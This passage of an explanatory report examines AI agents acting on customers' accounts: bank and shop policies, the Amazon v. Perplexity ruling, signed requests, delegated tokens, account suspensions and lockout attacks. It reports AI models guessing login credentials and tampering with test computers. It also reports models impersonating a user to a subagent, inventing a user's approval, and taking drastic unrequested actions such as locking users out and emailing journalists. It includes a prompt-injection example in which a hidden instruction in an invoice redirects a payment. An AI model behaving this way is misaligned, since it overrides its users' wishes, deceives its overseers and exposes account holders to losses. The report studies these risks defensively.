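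Banks also stand to lose money, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earns the most. In *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 张 cites an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that agents could move money from current accounts paying 0.1% on average to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that would raise a household's yearly interest from $10 to at least $330. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half of the three banks' combined annual profit.

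JPMorgan and Schwab are developing their own automated money tools. This gives banks a reason to keep restricting outside agents even after solving the safety problem, though their safety concerns can still be sincere. A fair test will be whether banks eventually let an outside agent move money to a competitor once the customer has confirmed the transfer.

For now, most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances but not spend money. Sunil (2026) reports in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* that Citi permits this only through providers it has approved. She also quotes Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, as wanting "a human in the loop" to authorise money leaving an account.

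In its launch announcement for Muse, Meta said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage without seeing them (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). That should make passwords harder to steal from the agent, but it doesn't help the bank, which still receives a correct password and can't tell who is using it.

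### Google and OpenClaw

A service can know which customer is behind an agent and still object to the agent. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to an AI model of their choice. In early 2026, some users connected it to Google's models through Antigravity, Google's coding app. Signing in to Antigravity produces a token, a string of characters that shows Google's servers the user has logged in. The users gave this token to OpenClaw or similar tools, so the tools' requests reached Google as if they came from Antigravity.

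Google sold Antigravity access by subscription, while developers who connect their own software normally pay by usage. An agent can run all day, so it may use far more computing power than a person typing in the app. In February 2026, Google cut off these users without warning, including some who paid about $250 a month for its top AI plan. Varun Mohan, who worked on Antigravity at Google, wrote on X that the extra traffic had badly degraded the service for others. He acknowledged that some users had not known they were breaking the rules.

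Reports differ on how far the restrictions went. Some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, while other reports described only the loss of Antigravity and related AI tools. Google began lifting the restrictions on February 27.

Google had a legitimate complaint, but the people it cut off were paying customers using their own logins. It could have rejected requests from outside tools with a message explaining the rule, and restricted only customers who kept using those tools. By November, Google's stated policy was close to this.

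### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are fighting in court over whether an agent needs the shop's permission as well as the customer's. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Comet's agent, the Assistant, shopped there anyway. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. This made the Assistant harder for Amazon to block.

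Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on August 4.

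Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, gave the court's reasoning:

1. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that means a person or company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who gains access.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly.
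3. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Amazon is unlikely to show that Perplexity did so.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which a court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the earlier court had assumed, without examining the question, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook.

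Several groups that defend users' access to online services opposed Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others explained to the court how Comet works. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The court wrote that banning the Assistant from Amazon "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

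Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In an amended complaint filed on September 21, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied more on contract law. The case continues in the district court.

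The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. It also objected that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages, which is a commercial concern rather than a security one.

The August ruling concerns only an agent on the shopper's own machine, and it might not protect one that contacts Amazon directly from a data centre. It also doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

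If an agent's access to a store counts as the customer's own, she may also be the one breaking the store's rules. Amazon told Muse users that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Turning the agent away does her little harm, but if the store closed her account, she could also lose everything else she uses it for.

### Four policies

A service can ban all agents, tolerate them, admit those that identify themselves, or give them a separate interface with delegated access, which lets them act within set limits without the owner's password.

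| Policy | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all agents | The rule is simple, and it stops many agents' mistakes | Agents have a reason to disguise themselves as people |
| Tolerate them | Customers can use any agent | The service can't tell an agent from a thief's script |
| Admit identified agents | The service can hold a known company responsible | Small and home-made agents may find it hard to qualify |
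| Separate interface | The service knows what the customer allowed | It takes work to build, and the service controls what agents can do |

A ban is hardest to enforce against agents like Comet's, which work through the customer's own browser. It mostly stops agents that identify themselves or run in recognisable data centres. A shop could reasonably tolerate agents where they can do little harm, such as on public product pages, but require them to identify themselves at checkout and still ask the customer to confirm an expensive order.

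If many honest agents identify themselves, the rest of the automated traffic becomes easier to judge. In the earlier example, the bank saw 5,000 logins by customers' agents and 200 by thieves. If 4,000 of the agents' logins carry reliable identification and none of the thieves' do, 1,200 unidentified logins remain, of which about 17% are thieves'. If 4,950 are identified, the share rises to 80%. The bank can then be much stricter with unidentified software, but this hurts the customers behind the remaining 50 logins, who may simply prefer to run their own agent.

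### How a service checks a signed request

A user-agent string is a poor form of identification because any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, uses digital signatures instead. A signature requires two matching keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. Suppose an invented company, Errand, runs shopping agents:

1. Errand keeps its private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its website.
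2. When its agent requests a page from a shop, it adds a signature that covers the shop's web address, the time, and an expiry time. It also states which key it used and where to find the public one.
3. The shop fetches Errand's public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The shop checks the signature against the key. The check fails if someone has altered the signed details or used a different private key.
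5. The shop rejects a signature that has expired. If the request contains a one-time number, it also rejects any number it has seen before, which stops a thief from copying a valid request and sending it again.
6. The shop decides whether it wants to deal with Errand.

The signature proves that someone holding Errand's private key signed those details. It doesn't show that Errand is honest or what the customer asked for. It also doesn't identify the customer, because Errand may use the same signature for every customer's requests.

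Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, adapts this method for shopping. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and it is tied to a particular page and expires after a few minutes. The agent can send further details to help the shop recognise a returning customer. Visa supplies the public keys of agents it has approved, so a small shop does not have to investigate each one.

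Relying on an approved list could create a new way for bans and blocks to spread. If Visa or a large shop withdrew its approval of Errand because of a few fraudsters, all of Errand's honest customers would lose access too. A shop could reduce the damage by limiting what Errand's agents can do while it investigates, and by letting customers finish orders themselves.

As announced in September 2025, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what the customer approved, called a mandate, which the shop and payment companies can check. If the customer is present, the shop signs the basket, then she reviews the items and price on her device and signs too. If she will be away, she signs limits in advance, such as "black running shoes, size 42, up to $120, before Friday", and the agent later presents that mandate with the item it has chosen. The bank can see from a separate payment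 record that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

These records should help after something goes wrong. If the agent paid $150 for the shoes, the mandate would show that it had exceeded her limit. A coalition of global banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). A mandate can't solve all of these problems, but it gives the bank more to examine than a card number and a price.

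### Access without a password

For a bank account, delegated access through a separate interface is usually a better choice than letting agents use the ordinary website. Here is how it could work for the woman with the electricity bill:

1. She asks the agent to connect to her bank, and it sends her to the bank's own login page. She signs in there, so the agent never receives her password.
2. The bank shows what the agent is requesting. She allows it to read one account's balance and to pay her electricity company up to $150 a month.
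3. The bank gives the agent a token that records those limits. It can tie the token to the agent's private key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it elsewhere.
4. For each request, the agent sends the token and proves that it holds the key. The bank checks that the token is still valid and that its limits cover the action.
5. If she changes her mind, or the agent misbehaves, she or the bank can cancel the token. Her account and password keep working.

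In a 2025 white paper on agent identity, the OpenID Foundation recommended that such tokens identify both the customer and the agent, so that the agent acts openly on her behalf instead of impersonating her. A bank can then stop one agent without blocking the customer, and investigators can see from the record which of the two made a payment.

ChatGPT and Perplexity already let users connect financial accounts through Plaid, which passes account data to apps with the customer's permission, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Data Aggregators Get Pulled Into the AI Finance Race*. These connections are for analysing spending. In April, the Financial Data Exchange (2026), a standards body whose members include banks, financial technology firms and consumer advocates, launched an initiative on AI agents that handle account data.

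Cancelling a token stops future access but doesn't erase the data the agent has already retrieved. Financial Data Exchange's *AI and Open Finance* (2026) points out that financial data may remain in conversation logs, transaction databases and an agent's stored memory. A bank that ends a connection should tell the customer this, since she may assume disconnecting also deletes her data.

### Whether the owner wanted this action

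A correctly signed request from an agent may still be one the customer never wanted. Suppose a customer lets an agent pay suppliers up to $5,000, and a criminal emails it a $4,000 invoice containing hidden instructions to use a new bank account. If the agent obeys, its signature and token are valid and the payment is within the customer's limit, so the bank would see nothing wrong with the authorisation. But the bank could notice that the customer had never paid this account before, so fraud detection remains useful after an agent has identified itself.

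The bank could also ask her to confirm the payment on her phone, showing the amount and the recipient. Asking about every payment would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and she would probably start approving them without reading. As a rough rule, the bank should ask when the chance that she doesn't want the payment exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). If an interruption is as bad for her as losing $1, and a confirmation would prevent the whole loss, that threshold is about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, for a $4,000 payment and about 1.6% for a $60 grocery order. A new recipient would easily justify asking about the large payment, but the bank could usually let the groceries through.

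## Giving an AI agent access to many accounts

An agent that books a trip may need its owner's mailbox, payment card, airline account and hotel account. In an account access graph, the agent becomes a node that gives access to many others, and it keeps working while the owner is asleep. This combination makes enforcement actions more likely and helps them spread. Owners and developers should plan for seven kinds of failure. Some have happened to real customers, some have appeared only in tests, and the rest are inferred from how fraud systems work.

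### More actions, more false flags

Suppose services wrongly flag one in every 100,000 actions by honest customers. A person who takes 20 actions a day, such as logins, searches and payments, takes 7,300 a year. The chance of at least one false flag in that year is 1 − 0.99999⁷³⁰⁰, or about 7%. An agent that takes 400 actions a day takes 146,000 a year, which raises the chance to about 77%.

This assumes that false flags are independent, but they may cluster, because a system that treats an agent's browser as suspicious can flag it on every visit. If false flags came in groups of five, the agent would still average about 1.5 a year, but the chance of having any would fall to about 25%. An owner whose agent was flagged would then see five flags at once, which looks much worse than one.

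The calculation also assumes that an agent's actions look no more suspicious than a person's, which is probably too optimistic. If they drew false flags five times as often, at least one a year would be almost certain. The closest public case is the suspension of No Kings' Instagram account, which Meta blamed on a tool that was reading at about four times human speed. That case involved speed more than the yearly number of actions, but an agent usually increases both.

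### One mistake on many services

Someone who types the wrong date of birth into a booking form will probably notice when the site rejects it. An agent working from a stored profile can enter the same wrong date at an airline, a hotel site and a car hire company within two minutes. Each company may independently find the mismatch and hold the booking or ask for identification. The owner then has to correct the date with each company. These problems all come from the wrong date in the profile, not from one company alerting the others.

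This failure is inferred, and the number of actions it affects depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. If the agent takes 400 evenly spaced actions a day and its owner checks on it every 12 hours, it could take up to 200 actions using the wrong details before the next check.

Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, to handle parts of a task. A wrong date in the main agent's instructions reaches every subagent, so their results agree with one another and the mistake is harder to spot. Less evidence exists about agents working together than about single agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's main behavioural audit, which uses thousands of simulated sessions, has thin coverage of agents working together.

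### Sharing an address with strangers

Customers whose agents run on the same data-centre computers can look linked, and one fraudster can damage the reputation of an IP address they all use. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent company's customers is a fraudster, and that a shop blocks any address a fraudster has used. An honest customer who shares an address with 99 others has about a 9% chance of being blocked. If 999 others share it, the chance is about 63%.

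This too is an inference, since there is no documented case of a service blocking an agent company's honest customers because of a fraudster among them. But services have blocked shared addresses for as long as spam has existed, and they could block an agent company's customers as a group in the same way.

The owner can pay for an IP address that nobody else uses, or run the agent in a browser at home. A new address has no history of legitimate use, so it may attract extra checks at first. Running the agent at home requires a computer that stays on, and if a service blocks the agent for abuse, the block may affect the whole household.

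### Losing the AI provider

If the company that supplies an agent's AI model suspends the owner's account, all of the agent's tasks stop at once, including those at services that have no complaint against the owner. This is the best documented of the seven failures.

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine fintech company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), employees relied daily on Claude's integrations with other software, its saved skills and their conversation histories. In its email, Anthropic did not identify the rule Belo had supposedly broken but offered an online appeal form. Access returned after 15 hours, following a public complaint by Belo's Patricio Molina, who wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive.

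OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, attributes the mistake to automated safeguards. But according to the email NDTV quotes, Anthropic's team had reviewed the signals to validate the system's findings. If that is accurate, a human reviewer wrongly approved the suspension of a whole company.

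*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post by alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, describes a second case. About 70 people at the company woke up to emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. Each email seemed to concern only its recipient, so the writer began checking their own recent activity for a possible trigger. Colleagues then compared messages and realised that the suspension covered everyone. Nobody had warned the company's administrators. Anthropic's reason is not public and may have been a good one, but if a single employee had broken a rule, the others lost their accounts because they were linked to that person's.

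OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a similar mistake with individual customers on June 5, 2026. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces its status updates:

- At 13:26 UTC, OpenAI began investigating login problems that also affected Codex, its coding agent.
- At 15:19, it reported that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended".
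- At 16:09, it declared that all the affected services had recovered.
- At 21:19, it was still finding more affected users and repairing their subscriptions and credits.
- At 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after the start, it closed the incident.

The updates do not include the number of suspended accounts. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917, a student, reported a suspension at 17:53 that day, nearly two hours after OpenAI declared the services recovered. Days later, the student was still locked out and could not access the outlines for a paper and an analysis of research data stored in the chat history. OpenAI's support staff moved the case to a private ticket, so it is unclear whether this was one of the mistaken suspensions.

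Appealing immediately may have been a mistake for some people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained of losing an early appeal while OpenAI restored everyone who waited. A support employee said that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it by hand, so it may have been a separate matter. But the employee confirmed that support can't reverse a final appeal decision. An owner should check the provider's status page for a wider fault before using what may be the only appeal.

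Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged another error in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), which took about ten hours to fix. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, customers reported wrongful deactivations at the same time and guessed that a fault in OpenAI's abuse detection had caused them.

A provider can also cut off customers without suspecting them of anything. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. DW reported that Anthropic blocked the models for every customer to be sure of complying. The announcement came late on a Friday (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An agent built on either model would have stopped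 working that night unless its developer had set it up to switch to another model.

Nationality and location can affect individual accounts as well. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access after proving their identity with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that, under a policy in force since November 12, eligibility for Claude depends on a user's location and a company's ownership, and that using it from an unsupported area can lead to an identity check. Some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. An owner whose agent books foreign travel should therefore check whether the agent will work at the destination.

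### Trying to get around a block

When a website asks a person to prove their identity, they usually do so or give up. An agent trying to finish a task may instead retry, use another credential or open a new account, which looks to the service like someone evading a ban. The owner could perhaps have cleared the original false positive with a code from her phone, but the new account may actually break the service's rules, and the service can close both accounts.

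While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks showed the model a login page without giving it a login, and rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic tested for this habit in settings without that fault, every Claude model it had released tried to guess login details in every test. In about 20% of the tests, Mythos 5.1 also tried to tamper with the test computer. Anthropic then removed about half of its computer-use practice environments from future training until it could improve them, because they rewarded or allowed such shortcuts.

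These tests show what an agent may do when it has no legitimate way to continue, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal work. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use, it found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). That is reassuring for a single task, but incidents can add up for a busy agent. If each of the 146,000 actions in the earlier example took one completion, a rate of 0.01% would mean about 15 incidents a year.

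Agents could get their owners banned this way if a service just applied its existing rules on evasion, but it is still an inference that they will.

### An agent that reports its user

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested the model in simulations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. When testers let it run commands on a computer and gave it instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one test, the model was an assistant at a fictional drug company and found evidence of falsified trial results. The simulated user had asked a loosely related question, but the model emailed regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene.

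Anthropic also used an automated classifier to search 414 simulated conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. The classifier found 58 for Opus 4, or 14%, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. This category is much broader than reporting a user, and Anthropic designed many of the conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so the 14% does not show how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

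Anthropic wrote that reporting wrongdoing might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. An agent keeping the books for the café owner described earlier would see cash deposits of about $9,500 every Friday, but might never have read the insurance policy that explains them. If it reported her to her bank, the accusation would seem to come from inside her own business. This example is hypothetical, and the evidence that agents report suspected wrongdoing comes from simulations.

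The September 2026 system card still scores models on whistleblowing, defined as "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing", and on contacting other people without the user's approval. Its discussion of the results singles out a different problem, which is that Mythos 5.1 is slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass steps that need human approval. Owners can guard against all of these behaviors by not telling an agent to follow its conscience or act boldly, and by not letting it change passwords or email strangers unless the task requires it.

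### Who is responsible

If an agent breaks a shop's rules, the fault may lie with the customer's instructions, the agent's developer, the AI provider or a criminal who misled the agent. The shop sees only the customer's account and can close it. Wells Fargo already treats an agent's actions as the customer's own.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes owning an agent from delegating to it. The owner is the person responsible for the agent, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires, but Alice is still the owner. A service that knows who owns an agent knows whom to contact, but the distinction doesn't settle who should pay if the agent makes a foolish trade within the limit.

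If the agent instead logs in as the customer, she may be unable to prove that the agent took an action she disputes. The OpenID Foundation's white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), warns of such gaps in accountability.

Even a detailed record can be wrong about what the owner wanted. Anthropic describes a case in which a subagent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started another subagent and told it, "I am [human user name] and this is my instruction". The user had typed only "post" and had not written the review. In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written, so a reviewer who trusted the record would have blamed the user.

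### Limiting what an agent can reach

Where a service offers delegated access, an agent should use that instead of a password. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends putting each permission in a token or other record, so that nobody has to infer it from a conversation. It also recommends keeping each permission narrow, because even a well-identified agent can misuse a valid permission that is too broad.

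*Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out several limits that an owner can combine. The owner can give the agent only some of their rights, or allow their use only under certain conditions, such as within one region. The permission can expire on a set date or require several people's approval. The owner can also cap how many times agents may pass the permission on. Zero is a sensible cap for a personal agent, although the agent will work more slowly because it can't divide the work among subagents.

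When a service does not offer delegated access, as many do not, an intermediary can hold the password, check each request against what the owner has allowed, and carry it out without showing the password to the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several such designs. The service still receives an ordinary login that its rules may forbid, and the intermediary becomes another company whose failure would cut the agent off from every account it handles. If a service bans agents, the owner should do the work on that service herself.

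Each service should have its own credential, so that the owner can cancel one without disturbing the others. The agent should not have access to the mailbox that receives the owner's password resets, but it can use a second one that receives only booking confirmations. Cancelling access is harder when several people share an agent, because one person's withdrawal should not cut off the rest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that cancels a single link in a chain of permissions and keeps the agent available as long as another independent chain still authorises it. Separate credentials take time to maintain, since six that expire every 90 days need about 24 renewals a year.

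Spending limits should cover both single payments and the total, because a limit of $600 per payment would still let an agent make 20 payments of $600. Even a limit on the total can fail if two copies of the agent use it at the same moment. Suppose $800 remains for the month and each copy wants to book a $600 hotel room. If both check the budget before either pays, both will find enough money and together they will spend $1,200. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money against both limits before it issues a single-use credential, so the second copy would find only $200 left. Any spending limit will sometimes make the agent miss a purchase that its owner would gladly have paid for, such as a $650 fare.

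Limiting the number of actions an agent takes reduces false flags. Cutting the agent in the first example from 400 actions a day to 100 lowers the yearly chance of at least one false flag from 77% to about 31%. The agent will check prices less often and may miss a brief sale. A separate limit on speed also helps, because 100 requests in one minute can look more suspicious than 400 spread over a day.

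### Stopping, keeping records and taking over

An agent should stop and ask its owner whenever it encounters an identity check, a warning, a refused login or a refused payment. It should not retry or try another way in. It should also pause any tasks on other services that use the same card or personal details until the owner knows whether those details caused the problem. Otherwise, it could give the same wrong information, such as an incorrect date of birth, to other companies.

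The software around the model should enforce this rule, because an agent told to follow it may still invent a user's approval, as Fable 5.1 sometimes did. The software should suspend the agent's credential when a service returns a warning, and accept approval only from the owner's own device. In several of the incidents Anthropic reports, an automatic check outside the model blocked the command. The rule delays work, particularly at night.

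If a service does take action, the owner will need a log that someone at the company can follow. For each step it should record:

- the time, the account and the credential
- the owner's original instruction, in her own words
- any approval, and the device it came from
- what the agent did, and the full text of the service's reply

The software that runs the agent should write this log where the agent can't edit it, and should label any explanations that come from the agent. The owner should also keep a copy outside the AI provider, since they may lose the conversation history if the provider suspends their account. The log may show that the service was right. It also creates a privacy risk, because it contains travel plans and perhaps passport numbers. Deleting entries once the time for an appeal has passed reduces this risk.

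The last measure is a backup for the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that some readers of the Belo story recommended paying for a second AI service, even if that meant duplicating work. However, instructions written for one model may not work well with another, and a second service would not restore a closed airline account. Doing the work by hand is slower but relies on fewer companies. Either arrangement needs a trial run, because an owner who has not signed in to an account for a year may find that only the agent has the current password.

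### A travel-booking agent with six accounts

Marta, an invented manager of a touring string quartet, has an agent that books trains, flights and hotels. It uses six accounts: her AI provider, mailbox, train company, airline, hotel site and card. The agent runs on a shared computer in a data centre, has all her passwords, and takes about 400 actions a day, most of them price checks. One night, things go wrong as follows:

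1. At 2 a.m., the train company sees a login from an unfamiliar address and asks for a code from Marta's phone.
2. The agent can't get the code. It resets the password through her mailbox and tries again, then opens a second account with her name and card.
3. The train company links the two accounts through the card, concludes that someone is evading its check, and closes both.
4. The agent tries to pay for the tickets on another site. After several attempts in a few minutes, the bank freezes the card.
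5. The airline and the hotel site are holding reservations that need payment by 6 a.m. Both reservations lapse.

The original check would have taken Marta a minute, but by morning she has lost her train account and the use of her card, and she can't pay for anything through the airline or the hotel site. Only her mailbox and her AI provider account still work normally.

She then changes how the agent uses each account:

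| Account | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Holds the only copy of her instructions and bookings | She keeps her own copies and has a second provider ready | $20 a month |
| Mailbox | Full access, including password resets | The agent reads a separate mailbox for confirmations | She forwards other messages herself |
| Train company | Password | A token for searching and booking that lasts 90 days | Four renewals a year |
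| Airline | Password | A token for searching, with each ticket needing her approval | Some fares expire while she sleeps |
| Hotel site | Password | No delegated access, so the agent searches without signing in and she books | Five minutes a booking |
| Card | Her main card, with a $10,000 limit | A card from another bank, limited to $600 a payment and $2,000 a month | She pays for large bookings herself |

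The second card comes from another bank because a bank that suspects fraud on one card may freeze everything the customer holds there. Marta also limits the agent to 100 actions a day and runs it on a computer in her office, which now has to stay on.

Suppose the train company makes the same check at 2 a.m. The software suspends the agent's train token, pauses other bookings that use the same card, and sends Marta a message with the text of the notice. She wakes at seven, enters the code and lets the agent continue. By then the train fare has gone up by $35 and one hotel is full, but all six accounts still work.

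Her AI provider could still suspend her under the new arrangement, so she spends a day booking without the agent. She finds that her current train password is saved only in the agent's old password store, and that she has never signed in to the confirmations mailbox on her phone. Fixing both takes half an hour. She also writes down how to cancel the train and airline tokens, because they would still work after the AI provider suspended her, and a copy of the agent running elsewhere could use them.

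## Preventing outsiders from triggering bans on purpose

Marta's agent caused its own flags, but a stranger's actions can also get someone flagged. According to Apple, Buttfield-Addison lost his account because somebody had tampered with a gift card before he bought it. That person doesn't seem to have been targeting him, but someone who did want to lock a user out would look for signals that outsiders can trigger in the same way.

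An outsider can deliberately get someone banned when the signal that triggers the ban is easy to produce and the company acts on it without checking who caused it. This does the most harm when the ban then spreads to other services, because the victim loses far more than the effort the attacker put in.

A detector's good record offers little protection against deliberate triggering. Suppose a signal produces 1,000 flags a month and 950 are correct. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, that 95% precision is enough to justify closing accounts. If outsiders then learn to trigger the signal and target 1,000 honest customers, only 950 of 2,000 flags are correct. That is 47.5%, which is too low to justify blocking even one service. The detector has not changed, but outsiders can now choose who is falsely flagged, so an error rate measured on ordinary customers no longer describes the risk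 to a chosen victim.

### Locking someone out with wrong passwords

Many login systems temporarily lock an account after too many wrong passwords, to stop attackers from guessing the right one. Anyone who knows the username can enter wrong passwords, and at many organisations the username matches the person's email address. An attacker can therefore keep the owner out without learning the password.

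In *Account Lockouts* (2019), Liu, Squires and colleagues looked for public login pages connected to Microsoft's account system at the Fortune 1000 (the largest US companies by revenue) and 1,066 universities. About 77% of the companies and 58% of the universities had at least one page through which an outsider could probably lock accounts.

The researchers found most of these pages by inspecting them from outside. They tested real lockouts at only one organisation, a multinational with more than 5,000 employees that had agreed to the test and supplied an account. The attack worked, and the company had no defence against it. Other organisations may have had different lockout settings, so the percentages, now seven years old, measure exposure rather than proven attacks.

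If employees use single sign-on for email, messaging and everything else, one lockout can stop all their work. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single identity provider served 42,232 other services. A victim would use only a fraction of those, but losing even a few dozen would be serious. Liu and colleagues also found that some servers passed a lock on to the whole organisation while others kept it within one group of services, so the spread depends partly on how the organisation sets up its systems.

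Requiring a second factor, such as a code from a phone, does not prevent lockouts. Microsoft's system requested the code only after a correct password, and it still counted wrong passwords toward a lockout. Removing lockouts would make passwords easier to guess, and the card industry's security standard required companies that handle card data to have lockouts.

Liu and colleagues proposed keeping several counts of wrong passwords instead of one. Login attempts from the owner's home network, which carry proof of an earlier successful login, get their own count, as do attempts in which the owner adds a private code to the username. A stranger can use up the wrong passwords allowed on the general count, but the owner can still log in through one of the others. This worked in the researchers' laboratory and slowed logins only slightly. It helps less when the owner is travelling and has forgotten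 the code.

Passkeys, which Google and others have introduced since the study, are another way around the problem because they leave an outsider no password to enter incorrectly. They help only if the service stops accepting a password for the account, or lets the owner sign in with the passkey while password login is locked.

A company can also limit what a lock does after repeated wrong passwords. It can refuse new password logins but leave the owner's devices signed in. It should not tell other companies that the account is disabled, because the wrong passwords may come from an attacker and are no reason to suspect the owner.

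### Tornado Cash's unwanted payments

On August 8, 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Tornado Cash is software on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network whose public record shows which addresses (the equivalent of account numbers) have paid which others. Users paid money into Tornado Cash from one address and later withdrew it to another, which hid the connection between the two addresses.

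Within days, someone began using Tornado Cash to send small sums to well-known people, probably in protest. This is called "dusting". Ethereum users cannot refuse a payment, so the recipients could not prevent it. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* reports that more than 600 addresses each received 0.01 ether, then about $19. The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* (2022) gives the amount as 0.1 ether, or about $190.

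Some financial websites then blocked the recipients. Justin Sun, who founded the cryptocurrency network Tron, and the newsletter writer Anthony Sassano reported that they could not use Aave, a lending service. Aave blamed a wrong setting in its connection to the screening company TRM Labs and quickly restored access. The block applied only to Aave's website, so people with enough technical skill could still use the lending software directly on Ethereum.

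TRM tells its customers whether an address is on a sanctions list, has transacted directly with a listed address, or is connected to one through intermediate payments. Each customer decides which of these to block. Blocking everyone who had transacted directly with a listed address caused few problems while those transactions were nearly always deliberate. Then dusting suddenly linked people to listed addresses through small payments they hadn't asked for, and many with what TRM called "unintentional" exposure lost access to platforms.

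Ignoring all incoming payments because the recipient didn't make them would also overlook people who withdrew their own money from Tornado Cash, since the public record shows those withdrawals as incoming payments. A payment into Tornado Cash is better evidence, because it normally requires the address holder's approval. A screening company could also check whether hundreds of other people received the same sum that day. TRM started letting customers disregard dealings from before the sanctions, which helped former users but not people dusted afterwards. It would not dismiss suspected dust on its customers' behalf without clear guidance from regulators.

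The Treasury issued its guidance on September 13, five weeks after the sanctions. Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022) reproduces OFAC's answer on dusting: "Technically, OFAC's regulations would apply to these transactions." Recipients therefore had to report the money as blocked property, but OFAC added that it would not prioritise action over late reports if the payments had no other connection to sanctions. OFAC amended the answer in November, according to Orrick. The September version covered the recipients' reporting duties but left unclear whether websites could serve them.

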